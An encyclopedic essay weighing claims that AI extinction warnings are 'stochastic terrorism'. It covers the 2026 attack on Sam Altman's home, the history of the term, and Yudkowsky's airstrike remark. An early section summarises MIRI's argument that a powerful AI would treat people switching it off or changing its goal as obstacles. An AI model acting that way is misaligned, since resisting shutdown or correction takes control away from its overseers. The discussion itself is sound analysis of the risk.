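# Accusations that AI doom rhetoric is stochastic terrorism, and how to judge them

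## What the accusation says and who makes it

Some researchers and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill everyone or end human control over the world. Since 2023, some of their opponents have argued that the warnings themselves endanger people. They argue that if a large audience hears often enough that a handful of companies are about to exterminate humanity, someone will eventually attack one of those companies. This is called "stochastic terrorism", meaning mass communication said to make violence by unknown individuals statistically more likely, though nobody can predict who will act or when. The accusation became much more prominent in April 2026, after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The accusers call the people they blame "doomers".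 "AI doom rhetoric" is used here as a neutral label for any public warning of this kind, whether or not it is true.

### Why some people expect extinction

The bleakest well-known case for AI doom is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It argues that machines need not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. It also argues that a machine able to carry out long and difficult projects must push steadily towards a result and work around whatever gets in its way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which needs no human-like desires to keep playing for the win whatever the opponent does. For a far more capable system acting in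 the world, people who try to switch it off or change its goal would be obstacles, almost regardless of what the goal is.

The next step in the argument is that developers do not know how to choose the goal. They train a model by adjusting it until it behaves well, which tends to give it goals that only roughly match what they wanted. Natural selection similarly gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which was once a fair guide to good food but is now a poor one. If the first system smarter than its makers has the wrong goal, they may not get a second attempt. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

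Other people who take the danger seriously give lower numbers. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying 10% over twenty years at one time and more than 50% at another. Hinton also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some warnings come from inside the industry. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes a wave of them in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Franzen and many others are unpersuaded. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's leaders,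 found its central thesis unproven and dependent on three open questions.

### The groups that give the warnings

MIRI is the oldest of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and MIRI says its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on that technical problem. It now says those efforts failed. Since 2023, much of its work has been telling the public and politicians that AI development should stop until somebody solves the problem.

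PauseAI and Stop AI are protest groups that people often confuse. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes both. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It campaigns for a halt by law and treaty. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose open letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's name. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

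Stop AI is far smaller. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cites a count of four full-time members and about fifteen part-time volunteers. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protest. Its members were jailed for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Both groups profess nonviolence, but in November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted a colleague, renounced nonviolence and disappeared. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and Stop AI expelled Kirchner and warned the police and the AI companies. Both groups say that the man arrested over the attack on Altman's home was never a member.

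### The accusers

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as they can. The best-known branch is "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Accelerationists were quarrelling with people who warn about AI risk before the accusation of terrorism arose. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, describes the quarrel in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" the month before, posted "E/acc!", and an account under the name "Beff Jezos" announced that nobody would trust the doomers again. Lichtenberg presents the fight as one over who should control AI companies and does not mention violence.

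By April 2026, powerful people were making the accusation. Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a tech investor and White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". OpenAI and Meta also back political funds that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had labelled the AI safety community "doomers". Companies and investors stand to lose a great deal if governments halt AI development, which is a reason to check what they say but doesn't make them wrong.

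At least one accuser did not invent the argument after the fact to exploit a firebombing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, asked in December 2024 whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", more than a year before anyone attacked Altman's home. In a Techdirt article published after Kirchner's disappearance, Weiss-Blatt described a process in which talk of imminent doom wears down vulnerable people until some of them become dangerous.

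Extremism researchers make a milder criticism and direct it at more people. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) opens with a film trailer in which tech luminaries deliver the apocalyptic lines. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (The National, 2026) reports on a panel where Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada blamed executives who present AI as unstoppable and all-transforming, because some listeners conclude that violence is their only recourse. Veilleux-Lepage and fellow panellist Mauro Lubrano, author of a book on anti-technology extremism, cautioned against treating calls for regulation as extremism.

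### Each side at its strongest

The best version of the accusation grants that the campaigners are sincere and that none of them wants an attack. It starts from their message that identifiable companies, run by identifiable men, will probably kill you and your children within years, and that governments are not stopping them. Most listeners will sign a petition or do nothing. But the audience runs to millions, it includes anxious and isolated young people, and ordinary morality permits force in defence of one's family. Jordan Schachtel presses this point in The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, the essay asks what moral framework allows someone facing an existential threat only to write op-eds. Telling followers to stay peaceful does not remove the inference that force is justified, because the premise behind it remains. Weiss-Blatt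 told Goldman that young followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". On this view, the campaigners had notice of the danger after Kirchner, and people who carry on unchanged after such notice share responsibility for the results.

The best reply grants that a disturbed person may someday act on a warning about AI. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, answers that this is true of speech on any grave subject, and that a society cannot deal with such subjects if it lets "the whim of any madman" decide what people may discuss. Violence also does not follow from the warning. Yudkowsky wants an international ban that states enforce under known rules, because a company that lost its chief executive would appoint another, and a company that closed would leave its researchers and its share of the chips to rivals. An attack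 therefore saves nobody and discredits the cause. The movement's leaders owe the public clear and repeated pleas for peace, and they make them, but they cannot guarantee that every listener will heed them. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) adds that without peaceful movements, people would still be frightened, but they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. If the warning is correct, staying silent could also lead to the death of everyone on Earth.

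Neither of these arguments fully answers the other. Yudkowsky shows that an attack would be futile on the campaigners' own premises, but the accusers need only show that some listeners will fail to see this. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, more or less conceded this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that it would be wrong to blame the safety community but that people can misread arguments about stakes this high as a justification for extreme action. The accusers' argument is also incomplete, because the possibility that someone could reason from a warning to a firebombing is not evidence that anyone did, or that the same person would not have attacked anyway.

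### Three charges in one phrase

The accusation is less confusing when divided into three charges. The causal charge is that the speech raised the risk of an attack. The legal charge is that the speech was unlawful, which in the United States usually means it was incitement (speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action) or a true threat (a statement that conveys a serious intent to commit unlawful violence). The moral charge is that the speaker is to blame.

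An invented case shows how the causal, legal and moral charges can lead to different verdicts. An engineer believes, after careful calculation, that the dam above a valley will fail and drown thousands. Every week she says so on local radio, names the company that keeps filling the reservoir, asks listeners to write to the regulator and begs them to leave the company's staff alone. One night a listener sets fire to a manager's house. Suppose we also knew, as nobody does in practice, that the valley had three such fires in ten years and would have had two without her broadcasts. Then the causal charge is true. The attributable fraction, the share of attacks that would not have happened without the speech, is (3 − 2)/3, or one third, even if no investigator could say which fire was the extra one. The legal charge fails because she neither intended nor urged any crime. Most people would also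 acquit her of the moral charge, since she had good grounds, a serious purpose and no gentler way to warn the valley.

If she had doctored her calculations to win listeners, she would plainly be to blame, though the number of fires and the verdict on incitement would be the same. If she had never gone on the radio, but had told a furious crowd with petrol cans to burn the company's office at once, she would be guilty of incitement even if the police arrived in time to prevent any fire.

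In the example, whether the dam is really about to fail matters a good deal to the moral charge but not at all to the count of fires. Readers may therefore have to reject the causal charge for lack of evidence even if they think extinction from AI is a fantasy, or accept it even if they fully expect extinction.

The accusers seldom say which charge they mean. Krishnan uses "incite", a word from criminal law, in a sentence that alleges no crime. Lehane's word "consequences" literally refers to causation but also hints at blame. Weiss-Blatt makes the causal charge and then the moral one, asking how long "the people fueling AI panic expect to avoid responsibility". Defenders also blur the charges. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a commentator called Tenobrus, who dismisses the idea of stochastic terrorism as unfalsifiable and adds that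 this is "not how responsibility or blame works". The first objection is to the causal charge and the second to the moral one, and either could be right without the other. Mowshowitz is more careful, and defends saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, as a claim about cause and effect, but tells fellow worriers to stop calling AI developers murderers, even if they think the word is accurate.

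### The questions to ask, in order

1. What does "stochastic terrorism" mean, and do warnings about AI fit the definition? This bears on all three charges, because some definitions require intent and others only a raised risk.
2. What have the campaigners said about extinction, force and murder? The legal and moral charges both turn on exact words, and misquotation is common in this dispute.
3. What does the record of the April 2026 attack show about the suspect's reading, contacts and motives? This bears on the causal charge, for one case.
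4. What have researchers found about public rhetoric and lone attackers in general? This too is evidence on the causal charge, and one case cannot replace it.
5. Would any of the speech count as incitement or a true threat, in the United States or under stricter laws elsewhere? This decides the legal charge.
6. When is a speaker to blame for what a listener freely chooses to do? This is the core of the moral charge, and the answer depends partly on how foreseeable the harm was and how well founded the warning.
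7. How did the same accusation fare in the disputes over abortion and climate change? Those cases test the causal and moral charges where people's sympathies may run the other way.
8. Do the accusers pass their own test? Some of them say that slowing AI down kills people, and AI executives have themselves warned of catastrophe. This bears mainly on the moral charge, since a standard that binds only one's opponents is hard to defend.
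9. What happens to lawful groups once officials treat them as a terrorist threat? The answer cannot convict or acquit a speaker on any of the three charges. It bears on how much evidence an accuser should have before using the word.

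## What "stochastic terrorism" means and whether AI warnings fit it

"Stochastic terrorism" has no legal definition, and scholars who use the phrase disagree about most of its meaning. Some say the speaker must want violence, while others would include a speaker who never imagined it. They also disagree about whether an attack must have occurred. Whether AI warnings qualify depends heavily on the definition, so the accusation means little unless the accuser specifies one.

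### From insurance to talk radio

In 2002 Gordon Woo, a mathematician who calculated catastrophe risks for insurers, published a "stochastic terrorism model". Statisticians call a process "stochastic" if its individual results depend on chance but follow a pattern over many trials, as with rolling dice. Woo's model estimated the risk of terrorist attacks and had nothing to do with speeches, but later writers often credit him with the phrase. *Van woorden naar daden* (Nederveen, Zürcher and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe review for the Dutch government, calls this a mistake because "stochastic" described Woo's model, not the terrorism.

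The current meaning of "stochastic terrorism" comes from a January 2011 post on Daily Kos, a left-leaning American site, published shortly after a gunman in Tucson, Arizona, wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. The pseudonymous blogger G2geek defined the term as using mass communications to stir up lone wolves to commit violent acts that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". G2geek also moved the label from the attacker to the speaker, describing the person who plants the bomb as only a "missile" and the person who uses the mass media to set it in motion as the terrorist.

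The blogger returned to the idea three years later with a hypothetical case. In *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies* (2014), al-Qaeda emails a thousand followers a link to a video that tells each viewer to kill one person and avoid getting caught. Three hundred people watch it. Within a month, thirty of them, who have never met or conspired with one another, have each murdered somebody. Al-Qaeda plainly instigated all the murders. G2Geek then changes the story in stages. The video goes on YouTube, where 300,000 people see it. On legal advice, al-Qaeda softens the wording to a duty to "destroy the infidels". Finally, a domestic demagogue with a national radio or television programme takes al-Qaeda's place.

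G2Geek's story starts with a case where one viewer in ten commits murder on instruction. In the YouTube case the rate is one in 10,000, and in the last case nobody gives an instruction. G2Geek wants us to blame the broadcaster as we would the al-Qaeda spokesman, but the reasons for blaming the spokesman were his order to kill and its statistical link to murders. The broadcaster gives no order, and the statistical link is much weaker.

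The broadcaster G2Geek had in mind was Glenn Beck, a former Fox News presenter. Beck had attacked the Tides Foundation, a San Francisco funder of liberal causes, 29 times on air before Byron Williams set out in 2010 to kill people there and at the American Civil Liberties Union. Williams wounded two police officers on the way and told the arresting officers that Beck was a "schoolteacher" to him. This is good evidence that Beck influenced Williams, but it isn't a statistical prediction. G2Geek also cited another of Beck's fans, who had shot five Pittsburgh police officers the year before, but adding that case doesn't make it one. In the same post, G2Geek narrowed the definition to "deliberate or reckless" communication and looked forward to a day when a broadcaster would be warned after one such case and prosecuted after two.

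The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij adopted the term in a 2017 book on lone-wolf terrorism. Their definition is close to the blogger's but adds that the violence has an ideological motive. They compare stochastic terrorism to an archer who shoots a hundred arrows and hits the bull's-eye once, through persistence rather than skill. But an archer aims at a target, so the comparison implies an intention that the definition leaves out. Hamm and Spaaij also apply the term to Islamic State recruiters, who openly call for killing, so it is unclear what sort of speech they mean.

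A hypothetical example shows what "statistically predictable" would involve. Suppose ten million people hear a message that raises each listener's chance of committing an attack in the coming year by one in twenty million. The expected number of extra attacks is 10,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000, or 0.5 a year. If listeners act independently, the chance of at least one extra attack is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%, in one year, and 1 − e^(−2.5), about 92%, within five years. This part of the idea is sound, because an effect far too small to notice in any single listener can make an attack by somebody close to certain.

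The same calculation works for any message that raises the risk even slightly and reaches enough people, so it ranks the speakers with the largest audiences as the worst offenders. A speaker whose words were a hundred times as dangerous, but who had only ten thousand listeners, would add only 0.05 attacks a year.

### How words are supposed to lead to an attack

Molly Amman, a retired FBI profiler, and J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, have given the most detailed account of the process. They published it in 2021 and restated it in *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset*. In their account, the process begins with an originator, a public figure or organisation that wants some political result and presents a person or group as a threat. The originator may joke about violent solutions, or merely describe the problem the target poses, but does not ask for an attack. News outlets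 and social media users amplify the message, and repetition gradually degrades and dehumanises the target.

The receiver is someone in the audience whom the originator has never met. The receiver reacts with anger, contempt or disgust, perhaps mixed with fear, and eventually reaches what Amman and Meloy call a tipping point, the belief that violence is justified and necessary to prevent an imminent and probably existential harm. Because the receiver now sees the attack as self-defence, even someone who thinks of themselves as peaceful can carry it out without feeling any contradiction.

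Amman and Meloy do not require the originator to intend any of this. The originator's attitude can range from naivety to a firm hope that somebody will get hurt. They do require violence, because the process is incomplete until someone attacks. Their opening example is the murder of Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, in 1170 by four knights who killed him after Henry II raged about him in front of the royal household. It is an odd choice, because the king was speaking to a room of dependants, some of them armed, rather than to a mass of strangers.

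This model supports the accusers of AI campaigners more than any other version does. The most alarmed campaigners openly say that an existential harm is close and time is running out, a belief that listeners in other disputes may have to piece together from hints. The listener has only to add that violence would help. However, Amman and Meloy also find urgency and threats of personal harm in benign political speech, and it is hard to see how anyone could ask the public to act without them. The malignant cases they describe also include language that portrays people as disgusting. They cite Hitler's description of Jews as "racial tuberculosis" and argue that disgust creates an impulse to eliminate its object. A forecast about what machines will do contains no such language, though remarks about the people who build the machines might.

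### What is wrong with both words

Nederveen and colleagues reviewed 63 sources, interviewed eight academics and studied three cases: the storming of the US Capitol in 2021, the threats against the Dutch minister Sigrid Kaag in 2022 and the attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019. They deliberately chose cases that had ended in violence and that others had already called stochastic terrorism, which should have favored the concept. They could show in hindsight that hostile public talk had plausibly played a part in each case, but they could not establish causation in any of them.

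The RAND reviewers object to "stochastic" because it suggests a probability distribution that nobody has. G2Geek had compared the phenomenon to tornadoes, which forecasters can expect in certain weather without knowing exactly where one will form. The reviewers use rain forecasts to make the opposite point. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain may be right even if the day stays dry, because past records show rain on one such day in four. Nobody has comparable records of how often a given kind of speech precedes an attack, and the reviewers doubt that anyone could compile them, because so much depends on context.

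The word "terrorism" troubled Nederveen and colleagues more, because it puts a very serious label on a speaker who may have broken no law, when there may have been no attack. They warned of a risk that political camps would call each other stochastic terrorists, and they advised people to drop the term. They published this advice in December 2024 (not 2020, as some references have it), more than a year before the firebombing of Altman's home.

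The reviewers see some use in the underlying idea. It can remind speakers that they may bear moral responsibility for lawful speech, and it corrects the view that lone attackers have no social world. For the purposes of study, the reviewers count a case as stochastic terrorism even if no violence follows, while Amman and Meloy require violence. Their requirement has the strange result that a speech given in 2023 might not count as part of stochastic terrorism in 2025 but count in April 2026 if it turned out to have motivated an attacker, even though its wording was the same.

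### Whether it matters that the speech is true

James Angove, a philosopher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, thinks most definitions leave out something essential. *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove 2024) starts with another of Hamm and Spaaij's cases. In 2012 Floyd Corkins, a gay-rights activist, tried to commit mass murder at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation, had listed it as an anti-gay group and put it on a "Hate Map". If neither the Center's intentions nor the accuracy of the listing matters, then the Center committed stochastic terrorism by publishing it, and nobody can call a hate group hateful without risking the same charge. Angove adds that the same reasoning would make stochastic terrorists of whistle-blowers who expose war crimes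 and scientists who report which organisations are wrecking the climate.

One remedy is to require intent, perhaps in a "soft" sense that Angove takes from the terrorism scholar Richard Jackson, in which people intend whatever they can be reasonably sure their actions will cause. AI campaigners would mostly not meet even this standard, since slightly raising the risk of violence is very different from being reasonably sure of causing it. But Angove puts more weight on truth, and argues that an act of violence should count as stochastic terrorism only if it was inspired at least partly by false or misleading demonisation of the target. Left-wing agitators who accused factory owners of exploiting labour would not qualify, however angry their listeners became, but agitators who invented stories of beheaded workers and called the owners animals might. Angove regards dehumanising speech as inherently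 false because its targets are human.

Applying this condition to AI reopens the dispute over whether the extinction forecast is true, which the accusation was supposed to avoid. Many accusers think the forecast is wrong, the campaigners think it is right, and neither side can prove its case to the other. Angove anticipates the question of who decides what is true and replies that the article's aims are mainly theoretical, which is fair but doesn't help someone judging a case. The problem is partly resolved because the falsehoods Angove chiefly has in mind are not honest mistakes. On that reading, a sincere forecaster who turns out to be wrong is not a stochastic terrorist, and the remaining questions are whether the campaigners believe what they say and how carefully they have checked it.

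A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author, Scott Alexander, objects to the whole concept of stochastic terrorism, proposed a similar rule. Under it, anyone whose accusation might plausibly lead to violence against the accused has a particular duty to check the facts first. The rule would apply to calling an executive a murderer and to calling a campaigner a terrorist.

### A label that changes sides

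For years the term was mostly an accusation the American left made against the right. In October 2022, a man attacked Paul Pelosi, the husband of the Democratic Speaker of the House, with a hammer. The science writer Bryn Nelson linked the crime to a conservative journalist who had appeared on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme that night. The journalist sensibly objected, in City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie*, that there was no evidence the attacker had watched the programme. UnHerd (2022) complained that progressives, once suspicious of the national security state, had adopted its language of danger and extremism.

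Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, used the term against Carlson in 2023. *Stochastic terrorism* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes her explanation on the radio that a person with a large platform will "turn up the temperature and target an individual until something happens", then deny any involvement. In February of that year, Charles C. W. Cooke argued in National Review that the left was applying a double standard, citing the plot to assassinate Brett Kavanaugh, a conservative Supreme Court justice. The right then tried to apply the label to its opponents. When vandals attacked Tesla cars and dealerships over Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration, Fox News' *Tesla vehicles and dealerships threatened by vandalism amid left’s backlash* asked why nobody was talking about stochastic terrorism this time.

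Cooke complains that accusers are inconsistent, but an inconsistent accuser can still be right in a particular case. Still, people who adopt or drop a definition according to the victim's politics aren't basing their judgment on it.

### Three statements about AI

None of these authors applies a definition to warnings about AI, but together they mention six features to look for in a speech. Nearly all the definitions include a mass audience. Amman and Meloy add a demonised human target and repetition, and they expect hints or jokes about violence rather than an open call for it. Angove requires falsehood, and G2Geek added intent or recklessness in 2014. The table shows which of these features appear in three invented statements of the kinds made in the AI dispute.

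| Feature | "Superhuman AI will probably kill everyone" | "Governments should ban it by treaty" | "These named executives are murderers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass audience | Yes, if made in a book or broadcast | Yes, if made in a book or broadcast | Depends on who says it and where |
| Demonised human target | No, the danger is a machine | No, it addresses governments | Yes |
| Repetition | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether others take it up |
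| Coded or joking reference to violence | No | No, any use of force by states is open and under law | Not on its face, but many people think force against a murderer is justified |
| Falsehood | Unsettled | A proposal is neither true nor false, though its reasons may be | False if meant literally |
| Intent or recklessness | Intent no, recklessness arguable | No | Recklessness plausible, intent needs further evidence |

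The call for a treaty is the easiest to defend against the accusation, not only because it lacks the features described above but also because it offers an alternative to violence. Amman and Meloy report that "last resort" thinking, the belief that no such alternative remains, is one of three warning signs that consistently distinguish terrorist attackers from other people who worry the security services. A treaty campaign would offer much less of an alternative if the same campaigners told their audience that no government will ever act.

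The forecast that AI will cause human extinction reaches an audience and is repeated, but it does not target any person. An accuser can fairly reply that listeners also learn which companies are building AI, and that this gives them a target. That is a good reason to judge a campaigner's speech as a whole. But naming companies is not demonisation by itself, since a campaigner who wants laws passed has to say whom the laws should bind. To show that a campaigner fits Amman and Meloy's description of an originator, the accuser has to find hostile language about people and show who used it.

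Among AI warnings, the accusation that AI executives are murderers best fits the term "stochastic terrorism". Murder ordinarily means a deliberate and unlawful killing, so building a dangerous machine, however reckless, is not murder when the predicted deaths have not happened. A speaker who means only that the executives will have caused everybody's death is repeating the extinction forecast in a form that invites listeners to hate particular people. Reach and repetition still matter, so an angry reply read by forty people should be judged differently from a line that a well-known author repeats on a book tour. Any account of what campaigners have said about murder should quote them directly and give the date and setting. A remark that is false, abusive and likely to put somebody in danger can be described in those terms without calling it "terrorism".

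### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose stochastic terrorism means any mass communication that makes an attack by some unknown person more likely. A forecast of human extinction from AI would then qualify if it makes anyone more likely to attack. So would a virologist's televised warning that experiments at a certain laboratory could start a pandemic, or a physicist's warning to a large audience that a new class of missiles will lead to nuclear war. Each gives a troubled listener a reason to attack identifiable people.

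An accuser who uses this definition has to call the virologist and the physicist terrorists too, or explain how they differ from the AI campaigners. The accuser will probably say that pandemics and nuclear wars are real dangers and AI extinction is not. That may be true, but then the objection is that the campaigners are wrong about AI, and the accuser needs to argue for that.

Requiring intent makes the definition too narrow. One definition in the RAND review, from the scholar Corliss, says that the speaker must intend some of the audience to carry out attacks. Islamic State's recruiters meet that test, but ordinary words such as "incitement" already cover them. Almost nobody else meets it, and a campaigner who sincerely asks followers to leave AI staff alone certainly doesn't.

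Some accusers answer this by treating the denial as part of the method. "Plausible deniability" appears in G2Geek's original post and in much of the later literature, and real demagogues do use it. But sincere and cunning campaigners would both condemn a firebombing, so the condemnation doesn't show whether a campaigner is sincere. If accusers treat a plea for peace as cover, and would have treated silence as approval, then no response to an attack could count in a campaigner's favour. An accuser who thinks the pleas are insincere needs other evidence, such as private messages that contradict them or jokes to friendly audiences about what ought to happen to executives.

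A usable definition would have to lie between these. It might require that a speaker repeatedly demonises identifiable people before a mass audience, makes claims that the speaker knows to be false or has not bothered to check, and disregards a known danger that someone will act on them. This definition would exclude forecasts and treaty campaigns but could cover some of the personal abuse. It would also require accusers to identify a speaker and a statement. Sriram Krishnan did neither when he remarked on what "the doomers" had "helped incite", so his accusation cannot be tested.

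## What AI campaigners have said about extinction, force and murder

Accusers mostly cite four kinds of statement by AI campaigners. Some are forecasts that AI will kill everyone. Others are proposals for laws or treaties that governments would enforce, with weapons as a last resort. Some campaigners accuse AI developers of murder or attempted murder. A few have made remarks that excuse private violence or come close to inviting it. When it is unclear where a statement belongs, it helps to ask who would use force, and against whom, if people did what the speaker wanted. For a forecast, the answer is nobody, and for a treaty, it is police or soldiers acting for a government. The main problem with an accusation of murder is that it leaves the answer unclear.

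### Forecasts that everyone will die

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building superhuman AI, under anything like present conditions, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares made the same forecast in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say on the book's website that they "do not mean that as hyperbole", in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #117*.

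That passage adds conditions missing from the title, predicting that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence with techniques and an understanding of AI "remotely like" today's. Nobody has built one yet, so people can still prevent it. A commentator called xlr8harder asked whether the title meant a probability of exactly 1. Yudkowsky replied that titles are short and almost never include probabilities, and xlr8harder eventually agreed that he was not misrepresenting the strength of the belief behind it. That seems right, though somebody who sees only the cover will come away with a more certain claim than the one in the passage.

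Jacob Coxon's post of September 2026, written on leaving Anthropic, is also a forecast. Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everybody before the decade ends, and denied in a second Fortune report (2026) that the post was a "marketing stunt". Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, a harsh criticism but a much milder one than calling someone a murderer.

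### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023. It responded to an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. The article called for an indefinite, worldwide halt, with no exemption for militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every GPU sold.

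In the passage people remember, Yudkowsky argues that if a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He adds that nuclear powers in the alliance should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Marc Andreessen and others soon described this as a call for violence, according to the podcast host Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's fears. Shapira said so in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, an April 2026 debate on his podcast. Another common reading appears in Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky answered on 31 March 2023 that the article had not proposed nuclear strikes on anyone. The alliance would attack with conventional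 weapons, and the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate.

This account of the article is correct, but Vice had some basis for its headline in the article's call for diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over "preventing a full nuclear exchange". The view is consistent if one believes a nuclear war would leave survivors and a superintelligence would not, but it is still startling, and critics were entitled to find it so.

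Critics were not entitled to change Yudkowsky's words. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the essay published after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky complains that some accelerationists have fabricated quotations about "bombing" and "nuking" data centres. An airstrike is a kind of bombing, so "bombing" misleads mainly by leaving out the treaty, the breach and the air force. Without them, the word could equally describe an attack by a man with a truck bomb. "Nuking" misreports the TIME article. However, Yudkowsky had earlier imagined, while speaking off the cuff, a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to uphold a worldwide ban. When reminded of this, Yudkowsky admitted having forgotten it, withdrew the example and apologised, but pointed out that it still wasn't a proposal to "nuke datacenters". Anyone who quotes the remark should also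 quote the retraction.

In the same addendum of 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." If the worry is what a desperate listener might conclude, that sentence deserves more attention than the one about airstrikes. It comes close to telling readers that no peaceful alternative remains, a belief that Amman and Meloy treat as a warning sign for terrorism. By April 2026 Yudkowsky had become more hopeful, writing in the later essay that politicians had turned out to be a lot more sensible than expected and ending with a plea to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

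### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky first defended the airstrike sentence on 30 March 2023, a day after the article appeared. Yudkowsky argued that all law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. A treaty that works may likewise require sanctions or a war. Yudkowsky had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein that writers should admit this openly, and said that critics who called the admission "violence" were punishing honesty. Yudkowsky also thinks that laws restricting new housing are wrong, but does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. The reply suggests that calling a treaty "violence" might itself "encourage actual terrorism", an argument of the same form as the one accusers use against Yudkowsky.

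In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argues that lawful force is different because it comes from a short list of known sources and follows rules that people can learn and obey to stay safe. He calls such force "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Under the treaty that MIRI has drafted, the expensive chips that train and run large AIs would all sit in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, Yudkowsky writes, the United States and China should first tell it plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. The plain warning is meant to avoid the need for a strike. He blames vague diplomacy for Hitler's belief in 1939 that Britain would not fight for Poland, and a similar misunderstanding for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

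Yudkowsky also argues that only governments could enforce the ban. Stopping one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm, because the benefit of climate activism grows roughly in line with the effort. By contrast, he argues, shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everybody would still die slightly later. A data centre in Iceland could do as much harm as one in California, so the ban must apply everywhere, and no private attacker could enforce that.

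This defence is hard to apply to a country that never signed the treaty. Two readers raised the problem in comments on a copy of the TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that the proposal goes "considerably beyond" an enforceable treaty, because it covers countries that have agreed to nothing. The other knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory unless that country has attacked first. Nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, offer little support for such force, since India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no country bombed them to make them join.

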